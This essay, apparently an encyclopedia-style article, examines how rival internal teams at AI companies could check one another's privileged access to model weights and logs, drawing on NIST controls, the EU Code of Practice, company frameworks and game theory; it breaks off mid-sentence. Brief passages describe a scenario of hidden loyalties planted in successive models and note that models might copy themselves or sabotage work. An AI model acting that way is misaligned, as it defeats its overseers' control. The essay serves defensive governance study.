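# Mutual oversight between rival internal teams at AI companies

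## Two ways to watch people with privileged access

Under mutual oversight, teams at the same level of an organisation check one another. At a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the security, legal, safety and infrastructure teams would each watch how the others handle the company's most sensitive systems. The more familiar arrangement places an auditor above the people who do the work and, if anyone doubts that auditor, another above the first, which still leaves no one checking the auditor at the top. Both arrangements rely on separation of duties, a rule that banks and accountants followed long before computers, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person or team can complete and conceal it alone.

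### What privileged access allows

Privileged access is the ability to read, copy or change systems that are closed to most employees. These systems hold model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Privileged access can also cover logs, the automatic records of who did what and when, and access rights, the settings that determine who may open which system. Someone who can change access rights can give people access to all the other systems.

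An AI company needs people with privileged access. Engineers who run the computing clusters need deep access to repair them. Researchers load the weights to train and test a model. Security staff grant and withdraw access rights and read the logs. A chief executive may not have an administrator's password but can give orders to someone who does, which is nearly equivalent for the purposes of oversight.

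The most obvious harm is theft. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nobody notices anything missing, and the only trace may be a log entry that the thief can delete. The company cannot recall a stolen model, and whoever has it can remove its safeguards. Someone who can alter training data or code can also do harm by changing how a model behaves before anyone outside the company has seen it.

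Secret use of the strongest models is harder to picture, because nothing leaves the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people might use AI to seize a state, describes what could happen if one person or a small group gained exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A chief executive could ask for such access openly, on grounds of security or productivity. He could also order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors until a compromised system reached an army, and he would have few human accomplices who could expose him. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to search models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and to build security that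 holds even against senior executives.

Forethought acknowledges that these arguments about what could happen assume systems much more capable than those of April 2025, when the report came out. The risk of weight theft doesn't depend on that assumption. But the two dangers require watching different people, so a company can let its executives supervise the monitoring if it worries only about theft, but not if it also worries about the executives.

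### The regress

Suppose an administrator maintains the servers that store the weights. She can copy them, so the company appoints a reviewer to read the log of her actions every week. The reviewer may be careless, bribed, or a friend of hers, so the company appoints a second reviewer to compare a sample of the weekly reports with the raw log. But the same suspicions apply to the second reviewer, and would apply to a third. Every overseer therefore seems to need another, in an endless regress.

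Adding people can even make matters worse, because each new overseer is one more person with privileged access. A reviewer must be able to read the log, and whoever reviews the reviewer must be able to read both the log and the reports. Overseers further from the administrator also have to rely more on other people. Her reviewer sees what she typed, but someone three levels up sees a summary written by people lower down and depends on their honesty.

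No company keeps appointing reviewers to check other reviewers forever. In practice, the chain ends with someone the others have agreed to trust, perhaps because of their position or because they have a reputation to lose. That may be a sensible place to stop, but it makes the whole arrangement only as trustworthy as that person, who usually also has the most authority to misuse.

### A chain of auditors: the White House Accord

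A chain of auditors is an arrangement in which each overseer has another one above it. A prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: President Donald Trump and, for the six companies, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The document itself bears the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which reproduces much of its wording. It concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their day, and it has four layers:

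1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal checking team. This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes the faults it finds.
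3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from both the internal and the external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies any faults.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes the result as a four-step chain. That is broadly right, but the signatories also have every layer report directly to the board committee, so the internal team cannot hide an external auditor's finding by leaving it out of a summary. This deals with the problem of distance but does not resolve the regress, because none of the four layers checks the committee.

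Within weeks there were signs that more overseers would be added above the board. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that at the signing Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. By mid-October a White House task force on AI had adopted a charter and begun a 120-day term. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, adds that the task force was commissioning a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. None of this is improper, and a government may well be the right body to oversee a board. But chains of auditors tend to grow this way, with a new overseer added when someone asks who watches the one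 at the top.

The accord is voluntary and carries no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It says that companies "should" put the four layers in place, so Republic World's statement that it "mandates" them is too strong. The signatories added that their companies were committed to the steps whether or not any law required them, and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei, who has pressed for a slower pace of development, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

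The companies have since accepted deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarises a White House statement on a meeting of 3 December 2026. The signatory companies agreed there that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They were to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their weakest promise concerns the board committee, which is at the top of the chain and on which the rest depends. The companies "will aim" to have one meet by 31 January to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, whose reporters thought that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still called it "nonbinding".

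Two details matter when using this chain against insiders. First, it deals with the behaviour of models. None of its four layers mentions an employee who copies weights, edits a log or borrows an unreleased model for private ends, although the people who operate the controls in the lowest layer would often be able to do so. Second, the company chooses its own checkers. It forms the internal team, and the clause on that team does not specify who appoints or may dismiss its head. It also hires its own external auditor. Business Standard notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

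### The same staff in a circle

In circular oversight, one form of mutual oversight, each team checks the next and the last team checks the first. Mutual oversight also includes arrangements in which two teams check each other, or in which each of four teams checks the other three. Circular oversight requires a company to reassign existing staff, but not to hire more.

Take the four teams from the beginning. Infrastructure runs the machines on which the company trains and stores its models. Security controls access and investigates breaches. Legal advises on the company's obligations and on how it may treat its employees. Safety tests the models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often with the usual safeguards switched off. A company could arrange them in either of these ways:

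| Team under check | Its checker in a chain | Its checker in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Security | Security |
| Security | Legal | Legal |
| Legal | Safety | Safety |
| Safety | No one | Infrastructure |

In both columns, security checks that administrators copy and change only what their work requires. Legal checks that security followed the rules when it granted access or investigated a colleague. Safety checks that the lawyers have passed on warnings about a dangerous model. The columns differ in the last row. In the chain, nobody checks what the safety researchers do with an unrestricted model. In the circle, the infrastructure team, which can see the jobs running on the company's computers, compares them with the tests the researchers have declared.

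A chain of *n* teams has *n* − 1 checks, which leaves the last team unchecked. Adding more teams doesn't solve this, because a longer chain still has a last team. If the first team checks the last, the chain becomes a circle with *n* checks, and every team is checked.

The administrator in the earlier example works in infrastructure. In this arrangement, security reviews her work, legal reviews security, safety reviews legal, and infrastructure reviews safety. Every team both watches and is watched, so no further team is needed to watch the last reviewer. James Madison had something similar in mind for the branches of government when he wanted ambition to check ambition.

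The table shows that every team has a checker, but not that the checkers are competent or willing to do the job. An infrastructure engineer may not be able to tell a legitimate safety test from an illegitimate one, and a lawyer who wants to avoid a quarrel with the security team may approve its investigations without reading them.

### Reporting lines and the shared superior

The table also leaves out the rest of the organisation chart. Every team has a reporting line to the person or body that directs, pays, appoints and dismisses its head. If the reporting lines of the legal, security, safety and infrastructure teams meet at one person or body, that is the teams' shared superior. At most companies it is the chief executive.

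For this reason, the claim that each team has "its own reporting line" is easy to misunderstand. It may mean only that the four teams have different heads, so the head of security cannot give orders to the lawyers. This helps, because a corrupt department head then controls only one of the four checks. But all four heads may still owe their jobs to the same chief executive, and the table would look the same if they did. A stronger version of the claim is that the reporting lines end in different places, such as with the chief executive for some teams and a board committee for others.

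It matters a great deal which of the two a company has. A circle of teams under one chief executive might restrain administrators, researchers and heads of department very well but do little to restrain the chief executive, whom Forethought fears most. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power.

Whether mutual oversight ends the regress therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a circle of teams can do without a final overseer, even when one team accuses another and somebody has to decide who is right. The second is whether the teams are in fact independent, or whether a shared superior can make them all comply.

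## How access, logs and investigations are divided among the teams

A security team can't reliably check an infrastructure team if an infrastructure administrator can delete the log that security reads. The company has to decide who can access each system, who keeps the records, and who investigates when something looks wrong before anyone can judge whether teams that oversee one another in a circle also need a final overseer. Standards for ordinary computer systems already cover much of this, but they deal with individual employees rather than rival teams.

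### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

In a payments office that separates duties, one clerk enters a payment, another releases it, and a third person checks the accounts against the bank statement at the end of the month. A clerk who enters a payment to a fake supplier can't release the money, and whoever releases it can't hide the payment from the person checking the statement.

The two-person rule is narrower, requiring two authorised people to agree to a single step before it can happen. A bank vault with two combinations works this way if no employee knows both, as do procedures that require two officers to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. The rule stops an abuse before it starts, but two people have to be available every time, so organisations tend to reserve it for acts they can't undo. At an AI company, those would include copying model weights and deleting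 logs.

Neither method works if the people involved cooperate in the abuse. Suppose one administrator in a hundred would steal weights if given the chance. If the company pairs administrators at random, and each person's dishonesty is independent of the other's, about one pair in ten thousand will consist of two people willing to steal. This estimate doesn't hold for two friends, or for two people who report to the same crooked manager, because one person's dishonesty may be linked to the other's.

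### What the American standard requires

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out both methods in detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this catalogue of safeguards for federal agencies, and other organisations may adopt it.

AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, requires an organisation to list the duties that different individuals must hold and to set access rights to match. NIST leaves most of the list to the organisation, but it requires that security staff who administer access do not also administer the audit function. Otherwise the same person could grant improper access and control the evidence of it. NIST claims only that separation reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion".

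A neighbouring control, AC-6, applies the principle of least privilege, so people get only the access their tasks require. Its fuller form also requires the organisation to restrict administrator accounts to named staff, regularly review whether those staff still need them, and log every use of a privileged function.

AU-9 protects the logs themselves. At a minimum, the organisation must guard its records and logging tools against unauthorised reading, alteration and deletion, and must alert named people when it detects any of these. NIST then lists enhancements for organisations that need more protection:

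- Write the logs to media that nobody can alter afterwards.
- Store them on a physically different system from the one under audit, so that a break-in at one doesn't also compromise the other. The storage system can also run different software.
- Let only a few privileged users manage the logging, because people under audit could otherwise switch it off or edit the results.
- Require two people to approve the moving or deletion of records, and rotate the pairs to make collusion harder.
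- Give everyone else who needs the records permission to read them and nothing more.

Someone also has to choose which events the system logs, and NIST lets the organisation decide who. This choice matters as much as protecting the records, because there is no record to protect if the system doesn't log the event.

These controls would stop a lone administrator from hiding what she did. But AC-5 applies to "individuals or roles", so two administrators who share an office and a manager can satisfy it. Mutual oversight also requires them to belong to different teams.

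### A possible division among four teams

The table below applies these rules to the circle from the previous section. It is an illustration, not a description of any company.

| Team | What it controls | What it can see | What it must not be able to change | Its checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The machines that store and run the models | Every job on those machines and every stored copy of the weights | Access rights; the logs | Security |
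| Security | Access rights; alerts; most investigations | Access requests, approvals and logs | The logs; the rules for investigations | Legal |
| Legal | The log store; the rules for investigations | Security's approvals and case files | Access rights; the models; past log entries | Safety |
| Safety | Tests of dangerous abilities; the list of planned tests | The models under test; warnings sent to legal; requests to delete logs | Its own access rights; the record of jobs | Infrastructure |

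Legal would be in charge of the log store because the other three teams all use or administer the systems that the logs describe, and NIST warns against letting people manage the records of their own conduct. Lawyers also have no need for access to the model weights. They would need a few technical staff to run the store, who would report to the head of legal rather than to infrastructure. Deleting anything from the store would require approval from both legal and safety. NIST also says organisations should consult legal counsel about recording what employees type or view.

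How well a team can check its neighbour depends on what it can see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls, logging and the protection of weights. Auditing a model requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce, but auditing the surrounding systems mostly requires the skills of ordinary security and IT auditors, whom these companies can hire. This makes the circle of teams more practical than it might appear, provided each check is modest. For example, infrastructure engineers can report a job that isn't on the safety team's list without judging whether the experiment is worthwhile.

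Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors with access to technical information give better assurance but increase the risk of a leak. When teams audit each other in a circle, every team is an auditor, so the company should let each one read only what its check requires, and only until the check is done.

### An emergency request for the weights

The administrator from the earlier example is on call one Saturday night when a storage machine holding the weights of an unreleased model begins to fail. She wants to copy the weights to a healthy machine. She has no standing permission to do that, so she files a request in which she gives the file, the destination, the reason and how long she needs, say two hours.

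The security officer and the safety researcher on duty must both approve the request. The security officer's team controls access rights, and the safety researcher knows how much harm a stray copy of this model could do. Each approves separately, under their own name, and neither belongs to the administrator's team. Legal takes no part because it must review the decision afterwards. NIST control AU-10 also applies to this step. It says the organisation should keep proof of who approved what, so that nobody can deny it later.

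Once both have approved, the access system opens that one file to the administrator for two hours. The access system and the storage machines send timestamped entries to legal's log store as events happen, so she doesn't write the record of her own actions. The company also keeps a register of everywhere the weights are stored. The register now has to show two copies until she deletes the one on the failing machine.

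On Monday, security compares what the administrator did with what she had asked to do. Legal reviews security's part by checking whether both approvals came before the file opened, whether the stated reason was adequate, and whether access ended on time. Safety confirms that legal did its review and that no log entries are missing. Infrastructure checks the weekend's jobs in case someone in safety used the new copy for a test that wasn't on the list.

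Suppose the log shows a third copy, on a machine that isn't in the register. Security would normally investigate, but its own officer approved the access, and a sensible rule is that no team investigates a decision it took part in. Infrastructure made the request, and security and safety approved it, so legal is the only one of the four teams that can open the inquiry, probably with help from an outside forensic firm. If the evidence also implicated legal, no uninvolved team would remain.

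The researcher might also fail to answer the phone. NIST does not expect two approvals when an immediate response is necessary to protect the public or the environment, but a failing disk is not that kind of emergency, so the request should go to a deputy in safety or wait. For real emergencies, the company could accept a single approval if it logs the case as an exception and legal reviews it the same day. Someone should count these exceptions, because the two-person rule stops working if they become routine. The procedure also does not stop a senior executive from calling both officers and urging them to approve.

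### When all four teams depend on one system

The example assumes that the company has separated its systems as well as its teams. Sharing one set of systems among the teams is cheaper, but it can undo much of the separation even if the table stays the same.

The identity system, which confirms that employees are who they claim to be, is one such weak point. If every approval passes through a single identity system, every approval depends on the people who administer it, and approval from two teams may offer little more assurance than approval from one. A single log store has a similar drawback. If its record is incomplete, four teams can examine it carefully and all reach the same wrong conclusion. A company may also have one group of administrators who maintain all four teams' computers. That group is a potential common cause, meaning one event or person that makes several supposedly independent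 checks fail together.

NIST partly anticipates this when it advises organisations to consider all their systems together when separating duties. The company could appoint separate administrators for the identity system, or keep a second copy of the log under another team's control. But each duplicate system needs staff who will also have privileged access, so the company will probably do best to duplicate only the records and approvals that concern the weights and the logs.

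### The European Code of Practice

NIST's catalogue deals with systems and accounts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with the company's organisation chart. It is a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the providers of the most advanced models, and many of them have committed to the Code. Its subject is "systemic risk", which covers chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for these risks into four parts:

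| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and watching how it goes | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
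| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar |

A company that follows this allocation counts as meeting the measure, although it may choose another that suits its structure. Under one rule in the allocation, which closely resembles separation of duties, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for the business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. The company must also give everyone who holds one of these responsibilities suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

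This measure prevents the head of research from being the main monitor of research, but the Code does not mention legal, security, safety or infrastructure teams checking one another. It assigns responsibilities to levels of the company, so a company could meet the measure even if security, legal and safety all answered to the same chief risk officer.

An appendix to the chapter covers security, and much of it would help the four teams. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights of unreleased models, and receives an alert when someone copies them to a device it does not manage. It lists the people and software that may have access, and reviews the list at least every six months. It also limits how many people can reach the weights without extra protections. To guard against insiders, it runs background checks, trains staff to recognise and report threats,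 looks for tampering in training data, and periodically tests the integrity of its personnel. Under the appendix, possible insiders include AI models, which might try to copy themselves or sabotage the company's work, so the company also has to run models inside isolated environments.

The appendix does not mention a two-person rule for access to the weights. It also does not separate the people who grant access from the people who keep the logs, the one division NIST insists on. It assigns both alert monitoring and incident handling to a single security team. The Code would allow a stricter division among teams, because a company may replace any of the listed measures if it explains to the EU's AI Office how its alternative achieves the same objective.

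### What the companies have published

The companies' own frameworks mainly cover the dangers of their models. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times in 2026. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February, it described the policy as voluntary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy now requires Anthropic's security to protect against insider threats, and it recommends that the whole industry extend this protection "up to and including the CEO". The policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. The clause about chief executives is only a recommendation, but it is notable coming from a leading AI company.

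Anthropic has mostly added oversight from people outside the teams. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer from the first version of the policy through version 2.2. Version 3.2, of April 2026, gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management. The trust may request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. According to Anthropic, the trust must also approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Both arrangements may be useful, but neither has one internal team check another.

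OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the EU Code with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's framework covers significant AI agents used only internally. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who favour restricting powerful systems to "vetted user groups and use cases". Both points concern which systems and users the rules cover, but neither specifies which team would notice if a vetted group misused its access.

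A framework also doesn't show everything a company does in practice. A company may require two approvals for every copy of its weights without announcing it, and a security team has good reasons to keep such details private. Outsiders then have to take the arrangement on trust. Gomez and colleagues found that companies obtain general security certificates and outside checks of particular model abilities. They found little evidence of assurance about the companies' organisational controls or whether they follow their own frameworks.

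### Apollo Research's proposals

Stix and her colleagues wrote their paper for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It concerns internal deployment, the use of a model only within the company that built it. They call their plan a first prototype and base it on comparisons with other dangerous industries rather than on a trial at an AI company.

The plan creates an Internal Deployment Team, made up of technical and governance staff, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The team tests a new model before anyone in the company may use it and reports the results to the board, which decides whether the company may use the model. If the board approves, it writes a policy on who may use the model and for what purpose, and the team implements the restrictions. Selected staff with a security clearance, such as security researchers, might have full access,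 while product and sales staff would have little or none. The same policy would apply to AI systems that use other AI systems.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies designing these restrictions learn from the dual control of nuclear weapons and from software that requires several people to authorise an action. Permissions would expire after a set time. No employee could carry out a large retraining of a model without monitoring. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss, and rely on alerts and automatic lockouts when someone breaks the policy. The company would keep records detailed enough for independent experts to examine later, or even for inspectors stationed at the company, as they are at nuclear plants.

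This is the most detailed of the published plans discussed here, and under it the board would have caught the third copy of the weights in the example if it had been watching the right records. Its weakness is that it gives the team too many jobs: testing the model, applying the restrictions, and writing the report on which the board bases its decision. The board's own access to usage records partly makes up for this, but a board of outsiders would need company staff to run its dashboards and logs. A company could improve the plan by dividing the work as in the table above, so that the safety team tests the model, security applies the restrictions, and legal keeps the records.

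The two bodies also form a short chain of auditors. Stix and colleagues would fill the board with independent experts whom the company appoints or, once models bear on national security, with officials from government agencies. They concede that an external board can fail, because much depends on what final authority it has and on who can disband or overrule it.

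## Why watching in a circle can end the regress

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives, since nobody could trust the guards either. Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* found it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz looked for ways to end the regress without assuming, as Plato did, that guardians are good.

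### Three guards and a treasure

In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so the guards form a circle, as the four teams do.

Hurwicz says the circle works provided that watching another guard makes that guard behave truthfully. He doesn't work out when this would happen, although nearly all of his argument depends on it. If watching doesn't have this effect, the three guards could all watch each other and the treasure could still be stolen.

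The lecture also gives reasons not to assume the condition holds. Economists often describe an institution as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing only his own behaviour. Some claimed that such an outcome needs no enforcement. Hurwicz replied that they were counting only the moves the rules allow, whereas real players can also make forbidden ones. For example, a company may tell its security team to review the week's log and either clear it or report a problem, but the team can also clear the log without opening it.

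Hurwicz still thought that people often enforce rules well enough, and he described several ways the regress can end. Sometimes a physical device enforces the rule, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Similarly, storage that nobody can alter protects logs from tampering.

Hurwicz gave more weight to people he called "intervenors". An intervenor's ethical standards rule out corruption, and he or she can also discourage it in others through power, money, charisma, public respect or other means. Hurwicz had certain judges in mind and thought such people were rare but real. If the last guard in a chain is an intervenor, the chain can safely stop there. Any guard in the circle can also be an intervenor.

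Voters can end the regress even if nobody is that upright. Suppose the police and their elected supervisors are corrupt. Citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the police. The police also guard the citizens, so this is a kind of circle. An AI company has no close equivalent, because shareholders may elect its directors but rarely learn how its staff handle model weights.

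Hurwicz's last example is about ambition. The staff of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior unelected judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe they acted out of self-interest. Ambition gives a head of security at an AI company the same incentive only if the person who decides on promotions wants misconduct exposed.

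### A checking game

A small game with invented numbers shows how much depends on Hurwicz's condition. It uses the circle of four teams from earlier, in which security checks infrastructure, legal checks security, safety checks legal, and infrastructure checks safety. Each week, every team either does its check or skips it and signs the form anyway. A team loses 2 points for doing a check, to account for the working hours and ill will. If a team skips its check while its watcher is checking, the watcher notices with probability 0.5, in which case the team loses 10 points. If the watcher is skipping too, nobody notices.

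| | Its watcher checks | Its watcher skips |
|---|---|---|
| The team checks | −2 | −2 |
| The team skips | −5 on average | 0 |

Checking costs a team 2. If the team expects its watcher to check, skipping carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it checks. If it expects its watcher to skip, skipping carries no risk of a penalty, so it skips. Each team therefore does best by doing what it expects its watcher to do. With the same teams, costs and penalties, it is stable for all four teams to check and also for none to check, because in either case no team gains by changing its behavior alone.

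The chain does worse than the circle because nobody checks whether safety reviews legal, so safety skips the review. Legal can then skip its check on security, and security can skip its check on infrastructure. If the teams care only about these costs and penalties, the chain has a single stable outcome, in which nobody checks. Joining the ends of the chain to form a circle adds a stable outcome in which every team checks.

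Lengthening the chain would not help much. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), Bruno Strulovici studied an endless chain of monitors who have no ethical motives, sometimes miss what they are looking for, and can strike side deals with the people they check. He proved that they will not investigate truthfully unless the rewards can grow without limit. He suspects that Hurwicz's circle is vulnerable to side deals too.

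One team that always does its check is enough to rule out the bad outcome in a circle. Suppose everyone knows that the safety researchers will review legal whatever the other teams do. Legal then does best to check security, security does best to check infrastructure, and infrastructure does best to check safety. The same would hold if the reliable team were any of the other three. In a chain, a reliable team protects only the checks below it, so a company has to put its most honest people at the top.

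Most teams won't be certain that their watchers are checking. With these numbers, a team does better by checking if it thinks its watcher checks with a probability above 0.4, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*dF*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *d* is the probability that an attentive watcher notices a skipped one, and *F* is the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the threshold to 0.2, so teams can keep checking even when they are less sure of their watchers. But no penalty lowers it to zero, because a team that is sure its watcher has stopped checking doesn't expect to be caught.

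For the same reason, one lapse can spread if other teams learn of it. Suppose each team expects its watcher to do this week what it did last week. Legal is busy with a lawsuit and skips a week. Security, which legal watches, skips the next week, followed by infrastructure and then safety. Each team resumes after its watcher does, so the lapse keeps moving round the circle, with a different team skipping each week. If the lawsuit keeps legal busy for four weeks, all four teams have stopped by the fourth. When the lawyers are free again, safety is no longer checking them, so they have no reason to resume.

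Real teams behave less mechanically than the teams in the game. Some people do their checks out of professional pride, and a team that never hears about its watcher's lapse will behave as before. The game also assumes a penalty, which someone has to impose. If that is the chief executive, the circle still depends on a superior.

### Enforcement as a shared expectation

The two stable outcomes are not specific to the invented numbers. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize, had already responded to a 1998 version of Hurwicz's lecture in a talk he later published as *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009). It starts from a strict standard that Hurwicz had proposed, under which a rule is successfully enforced if obeying it is best for every player whatever the others do. Hurwicz came to think this standard too demanding, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by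 obeying when everyone else breaks the law.

Myerson therefore suggests a weaker standard, under which people can enforce a rule if each of them does best by obeying it when they expect all the others to obey. In the checking game, "every team checks" fails the strict standard but meets Myerson's, though unfortunately "no team checks" meets Myerson's too.

Myerson thinks a good theory of institutions should allow for several outcomes like this. For example, the American constitution is writing on old parchment, and anyone could write down different rules. Officials would punish anyone who tried to govern by the new rules, but only because they expect each other to treat the old document as the real one. Culture and tradition determine which document they treat as real. Myerson takes the idea of a focal point from the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is an option that people choose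 because each expects the others to choose it.

Myerson also finds a complication in the circle. A guard who watches another guard has to judge how well that guard watches a third, and so on. At an AI company, the safety team can't tell whether legal reviewed security properly without knowing something about what security was supposed to find in infrastructure. Myerson concludes that the members have to do some of the judging together, in a kind of court that hears the evidence against any one of them. If the court punishes someone unjustly, the members may lose trust in one another and each start to abuse his own power. Fear of that collapse helps keep them honest. A company that followed this advice would regularly bring the heads of the four teams together to review each other's findings, instead of having each team review only the one it watches.

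Myerson's account still includes a leader. He draws on earlier work by Gary Becker and George Stigler, who calculated that to have a financial reason to stay honest, an official must stand to lose at least the profit from abuse divided by the probability of detection. If an administrator could sell a model's weights for $10 million and had a one in four chance of being caught, she would need to stand to lose at least $40 million. Promising officials large future rewards can put that much at stake, but it tempts whoever owes the rewards to convict an honest official and keep the money.

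According to Myerson, rulers have typically dealt with this by gathering their chief supporters in a council and punishing a supporter only in front of the others. The supporters can restrain the ruler because he needs them, and they would misbehave or rebel if they stopped trusting him. Myerson is writing about states, where no higher court exists. Employees can sue their company, but a chief executive can usually replace them more easily than a king could replace his barons.

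Another economist, Kaushik Basu, asks in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) why "ink on paper" should change anyone's behaviour. In the traditional economic account, a mine owner weighs revenue against costs, and a law against mining adds an expected fine to the costs. Basu objects that this treats police officers and judges as robots who impose the fine automatically. They also choose what to do, and a law that nobody expects them to enforce changes nothing. He argues that a law works by changing what people expect of one another.

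His own game, about punctuality, involves no fines. Two people have a meeting, and each can make an effort to arrive on time or leave it to chance. Suppose a meeting that starts on time is worth 10 to each of them, the effort of being punctual subtracts 3, and a person who makes no effort is on time half the time. If the other person is punctual, being punctual yields 7 and being casual yields 5. If the other is casual, being punctual yields 2 and being casual yields 2.5. It is therefore stable for both to be punctual or for both to be casual, even though both would prefer to be punctual together. Conscientious teams could likewise get stuck not checking if each thought its own check was worthless without the others'.

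People can also get stuck enforcing a harmful rule on one another. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, Basu describes people who follow caste rules without believing in them, because they fear that others will ostracise them. Those others may ostracise rule-breakers only because they fear ostracism themselves. This circle enforces the rules very well, even though they are harmful. Four teams at an AI company could uphold a rule against reporting colleagues in the same way.

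Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea in an experiment that systematically varied participants' beliefs about the legal environment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough to produce the intended outcome, especially where enforcement is unreliable. They studied national law, and the four teams would know each other far better than a country's citizens do, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a memo announcing the circle would be enough to start it.

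A company could instead show every team, each week, which checks the others had completed, with some evidence of the work. Each team would then see that its watcher was checking and would have a reason to check too. The drawback is that everyone would also see the first lapse.

### The watcher who seldom finds anything

The game assumes that an attentive watcher notices half of all skipped checks, which is optimistic if there is usually nothing to find. Security might read infrastructure's logs for years without finding a theft. A report of "nothing found" looks the same whether or not anyone opened the log, so legal may be unable to tell when security has skipped a check and therefore unable to penalise it.

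*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a way to motivate a monitor when checking takes effort and only the monitor knows what he saw. A working paper that preceded it (Rahman 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the till and hires Bob to compare it with the bills every night. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he will give whichever report pays more without counting. If she pays him the same either way, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

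In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts.

In his formal version, *μ* is the probability of a night without a planted mismatch, and the effort of checking costs the monitor 1. The owner pays 1/*μ* for a correct all-clear and 1/(1 − *μ*) for a correct alarm. Suppose one night in ten has a plant, so *μ* is 0.9. Bob then gets about 1.11 for a correct all-clear and 10 for a correct alarm. He can expect 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, if he always reports that all is well, and 0.1 × 10, also 1, if he always raises the alarm. If he counts, he is always right and can expect 2. The extra 1 exactly covers the effort of counting, so slightly higher pay makes counting the better choice.

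Many organisations already do something like this, and Rahman lists a good number of them:

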